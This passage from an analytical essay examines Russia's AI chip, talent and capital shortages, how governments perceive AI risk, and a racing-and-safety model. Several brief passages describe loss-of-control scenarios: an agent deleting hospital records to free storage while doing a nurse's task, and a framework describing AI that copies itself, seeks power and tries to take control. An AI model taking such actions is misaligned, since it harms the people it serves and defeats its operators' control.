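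Sber, Russia's largest AI developer, may have at least as many chips as before. An expert close to the bank's AI team told the journalist Dobrynin that it had collected about 9,000 GPUs since February 2022, but Dobrynin could not confirm the figure. If they were all H100s, they would be nearly a third of what a run of 10^26 operations needs over a hundred days. If the figure is right, Sber probably has more computing power than it had in 2021. The export controls denied it the chance to grow as fast as its rivals.

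### Whether researchers can replace chips

How much a country gains from ending one shortage depends on how well its other inputs can substitute for the scarce one. Suppose that a country's compute falls to 16% of its former level and its talent to 25%. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for Russia, although 16% is also the share of its chip imports that remained.

If research output is the square root of compute times talent, it falls to

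√(0.16 × 0.25) = 0.20,

or 20% of its former level. Restoring compute alone lifts it to √0.25, or 50%, and restoring talent alone lifts it to 40%. Now suppose instead that the scarcer input sets the limit, as it would if every researcher needed a fixed number of chips. Output falls to 16%. Restoring compute lifts it only to 25%, because talent then becomes the limit, and restoring talent alone achieves nothing.

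Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution. If companies use 2% more compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, the elasticity is 2. The square-root formula has an elasticity of 1, and fixed proportions have an elasticity of zero. When the elasticity is above 1, companies can easily substitute one input for the other.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this number at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected or estimated wages, staff numbers, GPU rental prices and training compute for 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

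Their two models produced opposite results. The elasticity was 2.58 when they measured compute in plain operations, and −0.10 when they counted how many near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run. A negative value makes no sense in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The contradiction arises because operations became much cheaper while models became much larger. Laboratories bought far more operations as the price fell, which looks like replacing people with machines. But each experiment near the frontier needed more and more operations, which made experiments more expensive relative to researchers. Laboratories kept paying for these experiments anyway, which suggests that they could not do without them.

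With an elasticity of 2.58 and equal weights, output in the example country would still fall to about 20%. Restoring compute alone would then raise it to about 58%, more than twice the 25% possible under fixed proportions. The two estimates therefore lead to very different advice for a government.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. They admit that this could make the second estimate "badly wrong."

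The estimate supporting easy substitution fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way. A value below 1 would mean that researchers and chips do not replace each other easily, although Whitfill and Wu call their results qualitatively similar across such checks. With data from 2020 onwards, the estimate was 1.49, too imprecise to distinguish from 1.

Both researchers later helped to write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls the 2025 findings "inconclusive". It also cites an estimate that OpenAI spent nine times as much of its 2024 research compute on experiments as on final training runs. Whitfill and Wu had assumed that experiments used a third as much compute as final training runs. Their statistical method absorbs an error in this ratio if the ratio stays constant, but the error would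 distort the results if laboratories shifted towards experiments over the years. Nobody outside the laboratories knows whether they did.

The ideal test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress. Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. Because such a trial is expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If the scarcer input sets the limit, doubling the other should achieve nothing, whereas under the square-root formula, doubling either should raise output by about 41%.

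Budgets offer another clue. A company that divides its money sensibly spends more on the inputs that add more to its output. In an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute accounted for the rest, the illustration would become

0.16^(2/3) × 0.25^(1/3) ≈ 0.19.

Restoring compute alone would lift output to 63%, while restoring talent alone would lift it only to 29%. These estimates still assume moderate substitution and use the prices that rich laboratories pay, but they suggest that equal weights understate how much chips matter in this kind of research.

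### Why good ideas need large computers

Better methods may not make up for a country's shortage of chips, because some of them help mainly at large scale. In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI discusses experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. For the same result, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at thirty times as many operations.

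A small laboratory would therefore have gained less from adopting the transformer than a large one. It might also have chosen the wrong design, because a small test would not have shown how much the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The projected advantage exceeds 20,000-fold at 10^23 operations, but this is very speculative because the largest experiments stopped at 10^18.

Better data, by contrast, can help a small laboratory, and Epoch AI suspects that it explains much of the recent progress. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of its training compute, but someone else had to build BERT first.

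*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measured how much research skill can reduce the compute needed for research. Participants worked on eight machine-learning problems by proposing experiments, which an AI coding assistant ran on a single H100 for up to 40 hours per attempt. The benchmark was the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that benchmark, so it could do in about 17 hours what took the expert 40. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. Opus 5.5's attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the human ones.

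Good judgement can therefore replace more than half of the compute on small problems. But the tasks had quick feedback and results that were easy to check, and a researcher planning a run on 10,000 chips has neither. The saving is also small compared with the gaps between countries. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using almost 200 times the computing power of Sber's reported 9,000 GPUs. Even if Sber's researchers were 2.3 times as efficient as OpenAI's, the gap would still be more than eightyfold.

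If an AI model can choose experiments as well as an expert can, a country whose experts have emigrated can use the model instead. A shortage of experts would then matter less, and a shortage of chips would matter more, because the models also need chips to run. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025. But a Russian laboratory would have to reach an American model through middlemen, while one in Paris or Bangalore can pay for it directly. The leading laboratories also have the same models, usually earlier.

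### When Germany lost scientists and buildings

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the loss of researchers with the loss of equipment, using Nazi Germany's dismissal of scientists after 1933 and the Allied bombing of universities during the Second World War. Together, these events came close to an experiment that removes researchers from some institutions and equipment from others.

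Good departments attract both good people and money, so comparing strong and weak departments can't separate the effects of the two. When the Nazis dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents, some departments lost many researchers and others lost none. Bombs also damaged some departments badly and missed others. Neither loss depended much on how a department's research would otherwise have developed, so the departments that escaped show roughly how the others would have done without the losses.

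Losing 10% of its scientists to dismissal reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings and equipment to bombing reduced it by 0.05. If output followed a bell curve, the first loss would have moved a department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the second would have moved it to about the 48th. The dismissals also did lasting damage, while the effects of the bombing faded. Losing star scientists hurt most, because they attract other good scientists.

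Waldinger's four-to-one ratio in favour of people compares equal percentage losses, but Russia's losses were far from equal. Its chip imports fell by 84%, while between 11% and 30% of its active software developers left. Applying Waldinger's numbers to those figures gives a loss of 0.42 standard deviations from the chips and 0.22 to 0.6 from the people. This stretches the results well beyond what they can support, since it substitutes imports for the chips a country owns and programmers for professors. Still, even evidence that favours people so strongly doesn't clearly make emigration Russia's larger loss.

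Equipment probably matters more in AI than it did in German science of the 1930s. A mathematician could work without a laboratory and a chemist could share one, but nobody can train a large model without chips. German universities could rebuild after the war with materials bought on an open market, while Russia still cannot order servers. A computing cluster that isn't upgraded also falls further behind every year, whereas a repaired lecture hall is as good as it was before.

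The finding about persistence probably applies better to Russia. If the export controls ended, Sber could order new servers and might have them running within a year or two, but it would have no similarly quick way to get a team that has trained frontier models. It is quite possible that the chip shortage limits Russia more now but that emigration will do longer-lasting damage.

### Five countries with different shortages

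The table compares Russia with countries that have only some of its problems. The researcher counts come from The Economist's sample of authors at the December 2025 NeurIPS conference.

| | Access to advanced AI chips | Top researchers working there | Money and companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | US embargo | 6 | Insecure ownership, little foreign capital |
| Russia | US embargo, some smuggling | 10 | Sber is rich, private capital is scarce |
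| India | No US licence needed | 28 | Large software industry, little spending on frontier models |
| United Arab Emirates | US licences, eased in July 2026 | 28 | Very rich state investors |
| France | No US licence needed | 103 | One leading developer, much less capital than American rivals |
| South Korea | No US licence needed, makes memory chips | 244 | Several large technology groups |

Iran lacks nearly everything, so its weakness is as hard to attribute to any one shortage as Russia's, but the order of events there helps. According to Kiselev, Iran had a technology boom in the 2010s partly because sanctions kept out foreign competitors and rewarded investors who took risks. The boom ended when members of the elite seized the successful companies. On this account, sanctions were in place during both the boom and the decline, and the loss of secure property caused the decline.

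The argument is stronger for online shops and taxi services, which need customers and drivers, than for laboratories that need thousands of GPUs. American sanctions also became much harsher in 2018, when the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, and these sanctions would have hurt investors even without any seizures. Kiselev gives no figures that could separate the effects of sanctions from those of seizures.

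**India** is a better test of emigration's effect, because its companies can buy chips freely. Most of its best AI graduates work abroad. In April 2025 the Indian government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national language model and promised it 4,096 H100s for six months. At 40% of full speed, those chips could do about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10^24 to pre-train V3. Even if Sarvam used three-quarters of its allocation for experiments, it would have about twice DeepSeek's figure left for the final run.

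India had enough chips to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek's V3, but it lacked a team with DeepSeek's experience and a company willing to pay for several years of failed attempts. Frontier models now need more compute than V3 did, so by the standards of 2026 India is short of compute too. Bringing its researchers home would not be enough unless somebody also paid for a much larger cluster.

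**The United Arab Emirates** has the opposite combination, with a great deal of money and few researchers of its own. It has spent the money on hiring foreigners and renting or buying chips. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state laboratory in Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon 180B on rented Amazon servers. Training the 180-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens of text took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than V3 took the following year.

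Falcon was among the best open models of its day, so money can evidently produce a respectable model. But it scored about the same on a popular leaderboard as Meta's Llama 2, which used roughly a quarter of the compute. Meta had more experienced researchers, who would be expected to get more from the same compute. A single pair of models is weak evidence, though, because extra compute brings only gradual improvement even for experts.

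The Emirates' access to chips has improved greatly since then. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42, the country's main AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so together they could handle three runs of 10^26 operations in a hundred days. Much of that capacity may serve foreign customers rather than local research. The country also depends more on continued US goodwill than France and South Korea do.

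**France** has open access to chips, courts that investors trust and a well-known developer, Mistral. In October 2026 Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web. Few companies outside the United States and China have published a model that large. But parameter count is a weak guide to quality, and Mistral is not usually among the companies that set the frontier.

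The obvious difference is money. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion, or about $2 billion, in a funding round led by the Dutch company ASML. If it had spent all of that on H100s at $30,000 to $40,000 each, it could have bought 50,000 to 67,000, at most 4% of what OpenAI was using a few months later, and export controls did not cause that gap.

Comparing Russia with France suggests that the chip embargo doesn't explain all the differences between countries. In Sber's own tests, GigaChat 4 did at least as well as its French rivals. If the tests are fair, a state bank under embargo has kept up with competitors in a country that faces none. Sber's rich owner and protected market may explain this, or the result may reflect Sber's choice of tests.

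**South Korea** has more of the inputs than any other country in the table. It employs more than twice as many of these researchers as France, and its companies make memory for AI chips. Korean laboratories still buy complete AI chips mainly from Nvidia, but memory production gives the country bargaining power. In October 2025 Nvidia promised more than 260,000 GPUs to the South Korean government and four large companies, though the buyers also want them for factories, cars and robots.

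The government has tried to use these strengths to build national models. In 2025 it picked five teams to compete for support and required them to develop their own technology. In January 2026 it eliminated the team of Naver, the country's largest internet company, whose model used a component with parameters from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver borrowed technology, as Russian developers do, even though it could buy chips and hire good engineers.

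### Why six countries cannot settle it

The main difficulty in comparing the six countries is that they all do very little frontier research, since American and Chinese laboratories account for nearly all the compute used to train notable models. With so little variation in the outcome, the comparison can identify inputs that are not enough by themselves, but it can't rank them.

Unrestricted access to chips is clearly not enough, or India would be much further ahead. Money and access to chips together have not been enough for the United Arab Emirates so far. France and South Korea have good researchers, reasonably secure property and no embargo, but they are also behind. They lack compute on the American scale because nobody there has been willing or able to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on it. A shortage of compute affects a laboratory in much the same way whether a foreign government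 forbids the sale of chips or the country's companies can't afford them.

This suggests that ending the embargo would probably put Russia somewhere between India and France, not make it a leading state. Russia would have better models and run more experiments, but it would be just as short of capital. As China shows, an embargo need not cripple a country that has plenty of researchers, money and rival companies.

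Any finer conclusion would need more countries. If each of the three shortages were simply present or absent, there would be eight possible combinations, and six countries could cover at most six of them. The countries also differ in population, language, electricity prices, the size of their home markets and when they started, so one example of each combination isn't enough to tell whether France leads Iran because of its courts, its universities or its chips.

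Watching one country while a single input changes would be more informative. The United Arab Emirates comes closest to this, because the United States eased its chip controls on the country in July 2026 while universities and companies there stayed much the same. If laboratories in Abu Dhabi produce much better models over the next two years without recruiting many more researchers, a shortage of chips was probably holding them back. But foreign researchers tend to move to where the chips are, so the supplies of chips and researchers may well rise together there, as they fell together in Russia.

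## What governments fear from AI

A country's chips, researchers and money limit what its laboratories can do, and its government influences what they attempt within those limits. The government's choices depend partly on its risk perception: what it believes could go wrong with AI, how likely it thinks this is, and whom it expects to cause it. Officials often use the same words for different worries. A minister who calls for "safe AI" may want better defences against hackers, a national language model, or research on AI systems that don't follow instructions.

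### Four fears and how to tell them apart

| Fear | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Falling behind | A rival's army or industry gains a decisive advantage from better AI | AI as good as the rival's |
| Dependence | A foreign supplier switches off a model, or its model changes what citizens believe | Domestic control of the AI the country uses |
| Misuse | A criminal or an enemy state uses AI to attack a power grid | Stopping the people who intend harm |
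| Loss of control | An AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct it | Better methods for controlling the system itself |

One way to classify a statement about the danger of AI is to ask what would remove the danger. If it would disappear once the country had AI as good as anyone's, the speaker fears falling behind. If the country would also have to build and run all its AI itself, the speaker fears dependence. If everybody who used the AI would also have to mean well, the speaker fears misuse. If the AI could still do serious harm that its operators didn't want, even with all three conditions met, the speaker fears loss of control.

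An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, could delete a hospital's patient records for several reasons. If a hacker told it to, this is misuse. If a foreign company deliberately broke the agent with an update, the harm comes from the hospital's dependence on that company. But the agent might also delete the records to free up storage while doing a job a nurse had given it, which could happen even with the best domestic model and no one intending harm.

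Some worries fit none of the four categories. An AI system that does exactly what its owner wants can still put people out of work or leave pupils unable to write an essay. Many statements also express several fears at once or are too vague to classify.

### Putin's statements from 2017 to 2025

In his best-known remark on AI, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren in September 2017 that whoever led in the field would "become the ruler of the world". Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI*, interprets this as seeing AI as a route to dominance. The remark expresses a fear of falling behind, since the danger to Russia would vanish if Russia led. Putin also mentioned threats that were hard to predict, which could include almost anything. In 2019 he said that whoever gained a monopoly on AI would rule the world.

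By November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, Putin's complaint had changed. Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023) reports that at AI Journey, Sber's annual conference, he called Western models "xenophobic" and accused them of "cancelling" Russian culture. He wanted models rooted in Russia's own traditional culture. He feared dependence on foreign values, so even a Russian model of ordinary quality would have helped, whereas better Western models would have made the problem worse.

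Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023) reports that Putin accused some Western search systems and models of ignoring or cancelling Russian language and culture. A model can ignore Russian culture simply because its developers trained it mostly on English text, and this is a real weakness that Russian developers can exploit. The accusation of cancelling implies that somebody wanted to remove the culture, which is much harder to show. Putin also called the "monopolistic dominance" of such foreign technology in Russia unacceptable, according to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's AI monopoly*.

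Two years later, at the same conference, Putin rejected "a critical dependence on systems controlled by others" and called the matter one of state, technological and even "value-based" sovereignty (Sputnik International, *Russia cannot be dependent on foreign AI networks*, 2025). He also said that language models could influence the views of entire nations (Bryanski, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*, 2025).

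The fear of falling behind remained. In the same speech, Putin said that countries, and not only the largest companies, were competing to have their own language models, according to TASS's *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries*. A Russian model would address both this fear and the fear of dependence. It would only have to be good enough to use to end dependence, but it would have to keep up with the best in the world to prevent Russia from falling behind.

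### What Putin said in the autumn of 2026

On 1 October 2026 Putin warned of "digital totalitarianism" at the Valdai Discussion Club, a yearly meeting of Russian and foreign experts. He said it would be as gloomy and inhuman a dead end as past totalitarian societies. According to the Russian security news site SecurityLab, he also said it was dangerous to introduce AI without control into areas that matter for people's moral development.

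Putin called the introduction of AI uncontrolled. People decide on that introduction, so he was not warning about losing control of the AI itself. He said experts were worried that AI could become another attempt to reduce everyone to a common denominator, through algorithms that "someone" had tuned. He more likely meant a Western company than a government, because he has long accused the West of imposing its values on everyone else. In that case, he was repeating the complaint of 2023 in more general terms. If he meant a government, the warning concerns misuse by the state and would apply to Russia's own censored chatbots.

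Two weeks later he said that threats in the information sphere were reaching a new level amid "hybrid aggression" against Russia, according to the state broadcaster RT. This is a fear of misuse by foreign governments.

In his speech of 26 November, again at AI Journey, Putin touched on all four fears to some degree and revised his remark from 2017. According to the business news outlet RBC, he said that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, and that a country also needs people and autonomous systems to work together. The news site Infox reported nearly the opposite, under a headline that the leading country would rule the world, and quoted him as recalling that he had said so ten years earlier. He probably repeated the old remark before qualifying it. The economic news agency Prime and Haberler's *Putin, Moskova'da AI sahipliğinin dünyaya hükmetmeyi garantilemediğini söyledi*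 (2026) both support RBC's version.

Putin still worried about rivals after the revision. The newspaper Izvestia reports that he warned of the risks of lagging and called for the mass adoption of AI. But he had changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, and now put using AI ahead of owning the best model. This position suits Russia, which cannot train the best model, but it may also be right, given how quickly open-weight models follow the leading ones. According to the news site Life.ru, Putin told an investment forum on 1 December that keeping AI technology inside one corporation was practically impossible, which, if true, would rule out the monopoly he warned about in 2019.

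He feared dependence as much as ever. Infox reports that he did not want somebody abroad to be able to press a button and make everything in Russia stop working. According to another Infox report, he also argued that Russia needs sovereign AI because developers may have trained a foreign model on foreign values. Running a downloaded copy of a foreign model on a Russian server would prevent a shutdown from abroad, but it would not remove any foreign values from the model.

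He was more concrete about misuse than before, because he had a recent example. RBC reports that he referred to "black October", specialists' name for a month in which cyberattacks that used AI had risen sharply. He called for protection of the state, critical infrastructure, citizens and business, according to RT. According to the news site Monavista, he also said that AI could become a more powerful tool "in human hands", for creation or for harm, including in military affairs.

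Putin came closest to expressing a fear of losing control of AI when he talked about agents. A couple of years earlier, he said, models had only answered users' questions, but now they plan their work, use other devices and correct their own mistakes, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. He asked for human control over what agents do, as RBC reports. This doesn't show which danger he had in mind, because a person who must approve an agent's risky actions can stop both an agent that a hacker has taken over and one that has misunderstood its task. In the reported passages, he described agents as pursuing goals that people set, and blamed people for the harm. He didn't say there that an agent might do serious damage that nobody intended, which would have clearly expressed a fear of losing control.

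He also rejected excessive bans and said that blocking the technology was "simply impossible", according to Life.ru. This belief narrows what he is likely to do about any of the four fears, because a leader who thinks nobody can stop AI will look for defences against it or for a domestic version of it.

### Other Russian voices

Sber's managers talk mostly about falling behind and becoming dependent. Vedyakhin, the bank's deputy chief, compared AI to nuclear technology in 2025 and said that countries with their own national language models were forming a new "nuclear club". He told Fabrichnaya and Bryanski that the club was effectively closed, because catching up would be extremely expensive and almost impossible for a country that started now.

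The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one respect, because anybody can download a good language model. Sber also sells the national models that Vedyakhin says a country must have, so he has a commercial reason to make them sound as important as nuclear weapons.

Vedyakhin also worried that heavy investment in AI infrastructure might never pay off, and said Russia was immune to an "AI bubble" because it had not invested too much. This view is a little hard to reconcile with the belief that every day counts in the race. A year later Gref, Sber's chief executive, said that the bubble was deflating smoothly and would not cause a financial crisis, according to Vedomosti.

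Officials and security specialists are more interested in misuse. Shadayev, the digital minister, said that finding weaknesses in software now takes much less skill because AI agents can search for them in bulk. According to the newspaper Kommersant, he concluded that state systems must be able to recover quickly as well as keep attackers out. This is sensible if attacks become so easy to launch that some will always succeed.

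Igor Bederov, a Russian security expert, predicted a new class of attacks that use autonomous software agents. He told RT that it is difficult to teach a modern AI system something useful but frighteningly simple to teach it unwanted skills. An attacker may train a model to break into computers, which would be misuse, but a model may also learn to do so while its developers are trying to teach it ordinary programming, which would be loss of control.

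Some people in Russia do work on loss of control. The best known is probably Alexey Turchin, who has written about catastrophic risks for many years. He and the American researcher David Denkenberger published a classification of possible AI catastrophes by the AI's level of capability, from simple programs that spread like viruses to systems far more intelligent than people. Turchin has worked outside the large Russian laboratories, and nothing in Putin's speeches suggests that this research has reached the Kremlin.

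The armed forces say less in public. Russian diplomats have argued at the United Nations that existing humanitarian law is enough to govern autonomous weapons and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. A government might take this position because it considers the weapons safe, or because it fears that rivals would break a stricter agreement.

On the day of Putin's speech, RBC reported that Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, saw the approach of the apocalypse in the development of AI. He may have meant machines that escape human control, but a religious leader may be just as worried about people handing their moral decisions to a machine that works perfectly.

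Public opinion is hard to sort into these categories because most surveys measure general feelings. Russia's national AI strategy, as revised in 2024, put the share of citizens who trusted AI at 55% in 2022 and set a target of at least 80% by 2030. People in the other 45% may fear Western propaganda, telephone fraud or loss of control over AI, or may find chatbots unreliable. In setting this target, the government treats distrust mainly as an obstacle to adoption, whereas a government that took loss of control seriously might consider some distrust healthy.

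In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, but only 16% of South Koreans were. Pew did not survey Russia or China, so these figures can't show whether Russians are unusually worried.

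### What other governments fear

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan spoke at the same conference as Putin in November 2026. According to the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, he warned against new dividing lines in the world and against leaving critical technologies to a few countries. This is a fear of exclusion, which combines the fear of falling behind with the fear of depending on other countries. Kazakhstan would presumably feel it even if Russia were one of those few countries.

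**China** makes a similar complaint but also writes about loss of control. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. That September, a Chinese standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. The first version, from 2024, described a possible future in which AI copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. That scenario easily passes the test because it involves neither foreign suppliers nor malicious users. A standards committee doesn't speak for China's leaders as a premier does, but it is unlikely to have published such a passage against their wishes.

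**The United Kingdom** has expressed all four fears in different documents. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 said that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", which reflects fears of falling behind and of dependence. A month later the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and stressed the misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The concerns of the institute's researchers changed less than the new name suggested. They kept working on loss of control, and the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers tests of abilities that a model would need to copy itself to other computers without permission.

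**India** is more relaxed. In AI governance guidelines published in November 2025, its government included "innovation over restraint" among its principles and concluded that a separate AI law was not needed at present. The guidelines list loss of control among risks that also include malicious use, discrimination and threats to national security, but this shows only that officials know of the danger. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that AI's most feared disruption was the loss of jobs, which is not one of the four fears.

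**The United Arab Emirates** seems to worry most about being left out. In its AI partnership with the United States, announced in May 2025, it agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of chips. It accepted more dependence on the United States to avoid falling behind everyone else. Russia's leaders describe dependence on the West as intolerable, but nobody is offering them a similar deal.

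These governments differ more in which dangers they treat as urgent than in which they mention. China, which builds near-frontier models, and Britain, which tests them, discuss loss of control in the most detail. This may be because people who work with the strongest systems see more of their odd behaviour and can explain it to officials. If so, Russia's shortage of frontier researchers also affects which dangers its government knows enough to fear. But the comparison covers only a handful of countries, and Britain was interested in loss of control before it had an institute to test models.

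### How much a speech reveals

A statement is good evidence of a belief only if a person who didn't hold the belief would be unlikely to make it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a leader seriously fears loss of control. A leader who does would call for human control of agents in 90% of speeches about them. A leader who doesn't would still do so in 60%, because the demand sounds responsible and also helps against hackers. After hearing the call, the observer should raise the estimate to

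(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%.

The speech barely changes the estimated probability that the leader has this fear. Suppose the leader gives a large part of the country's scarce computing power to research on controlling AI, which 30% of leaders with the fear would do but only 5% of the others. The estimate rises from 20% to 60%. These percentages are invented, but giving up scarce computing power is stronger evidence of the fear than making a speech.

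Putin's speeches are fairly weak evidence of what he fears. He gave most of them at a conference run by Sber, which benefits when the president calls Russian models vital. He sometimes attributes worries to unnamed experts, as he did at Valdai. He also contradicts himself. According to Argumenty i Fakty, he credited Russia with a global advantage in AI a week before he warned about lagging behind, though in those earlier remarks he also said that a three-way summit had discussed the threats from AI.

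Putin did not use AI in his own work in 2025, his spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in TASS's *Putin does not use AI in his daily routine — Kremlin*. His views on AI may therefore come mostly from advisers and demonstrations, though they could still be sincere. He may avoid AI because he fears that foreign systems can manipulate their users, or because he is in his seventies and has staff.

### Is "AI sovereignty" a fear or a tool of influence?

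In *The rise of AI sovereignty*, Gregory Asmolov (2026) argues that Russian talk of this kind also serves to change what other governments do. He draws on reflexive control, a Soviet strategic concept that means shaping how an opponent sees a situation so that the opponent freely chooses what the other side wants. For example, an army that builds dummy tanks in the north can get its enemy to move troops there and leave the south open.

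In rough outline, applying the method to AI would begin with Russia's president describing the technology as a matter of security and survival, much as Soviet leaders described nuclear weapons. Governments elsewhere would come to see foreign models as a threat to their independence. They would then give priority to state control of AI, and the protection of citizens' rights would get less attention in international negotiations. This would suit Russia, and no government would have to feel that Russia had persuaded it.

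Asmolov finds three frames in Putin's public statements: AI as a means of dominating others, as in his 2017 remark; Western models as a danger to Russian culture, as in his 2023 speech; and AI as a way to make the state run well. Ethics and rights have little place in these frames, although the warning of "digital totalitarianism" is, at least on its surface, about human freedom.

The speeches show that the message exists. Showing that the Kremlin intends it to influence foreign governments would require other evidence, and showing that it works would require still more. Many countries have their own reasons to want sovereign AI. The governments of Brazil and Indonesia, for example, could see their dependence without Russian prompting when Washington imposed new licence requirements on their chip imports in November 2026. Asmolov accepts that countries of the Global South have legitimate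 concerns, and hopes that knowing about reflexive control will help people distinguish these from authoritarian influence. This is difficult in practice because both can lead to the same policy.

The simpler explanation is that Putin means what he says. He has good reason to fear that somebody abroad could press a button and cut Russia off, because Western suppliers withdrew in 2022. This fear also fits Russian developers' preference for Chinese models they can download and run themselves.

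The fear of foreign values fits their conduct less well. Qwen contains Chinese political restrictions, yet Putin has complained mainly about Western models. This selectiveness supports Asmolov, because a message against the West is more useful to Russia abroad than one against every foreign model. But his complaints could also be sincere, since the Kremlin may fear liberal ideas in particular, and a model that Chinese censors have approved contains fewer of them.

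In May 2026 Putin announced an alliance that would bring together business leaders and scientists from several countries to develop AI, according to *Putin announces international AI alliance* (2026). Asmolov's theory would predict such an offer, since it gives countries that share the worry a group to join. But a country short of chips and researchers would want partners anyway.

A government can also manipulate others with a fear that it really has. Comparing what officials say to different audiences would provide better evidence. If Russian officials stressed cultural threats when speaking to foreign governments but discussed only chips and cyberattacks among themselves, the cultural argument would look like a tool for influencing those governments. To show that the argument works, a researcher would need to find governments that took up Russian wording after contact with Russian officials,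 while similar governments without that contact did not.

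## How a government's view of AI risk shapes what it does

One view is that a government's beliefs about the dangers of AI drive what it does. A government that fears foreign models would use its chips for domestic ones, while one that fears losing control of AI would use some of them to learn how to control it. The rival view is that a state does what its chips, researchers and money allow, and its officials then adjust their beliefs, or at least their speeches, to match.

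If beliefs about AI risk determine policy, states that are equally far behind but have different fears should behave differently, and a state should change course after its leaders change their minds. If capacity determines policy, states that are equally far behind should behave alike whatever their leaders say, favouring rules that bind the leading states and opposing rules on anything they are good at themselves. Their stated fears should also change after their capacity does, as Putin's did when he began to play down the importance of owning the best model several years after Russia lost its chip imports.

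### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how the fear of losing can affect safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

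A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Enmity, *e*, is how bad a team considers losing to be. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5, the follower has 1.2, both know these values, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader takes full precautions, its score is 0.5. The follower can beat that with a safety level just under 0.7, which gives it a payoff of almost 0.7, compared with 0.5 if it lets the leader win. The follower therefore races, and the leader has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

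The cuts stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.6. To win, the follower would now have to go below 0.3, and letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3. The leader wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. In general, when the gap in capability is Δ, the leader's safety is

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

If *e* rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%, even though the technology is no more dangerous. If the gap doubles to 0.6 while *e* stays at 0.5, the leader can take full precautions and stay ahead.

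The risk of disaster also depends on what teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. In an example with *e* at 1, two teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. If neither team knows either capability, both take full precautions. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33%, because weak teams cut their precautions. If each knows both, the chance is 42%, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions. With five teams that all know every team's capability, it is 67%.

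These numbers depend on the top of the range, which was 2 here. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets this maximum as how hard the AI is to build compared with how hard it is to make fully safe. If building it is much harder, skill decides who wins the race, and a team gains little by cutting precautions.

The model assumes one finish line, one winner, equal enmity among all teams, and a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, disputes that there is a finish line, because weapons technology has always spread quickly to other states and AI is easier to copy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) keeps the large prize for coming first and reaches a gloomier result. In its model, the fear of coming second leads both sides to race however bad the catastrophe would be, because it would hit both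 sides whoever caused it.

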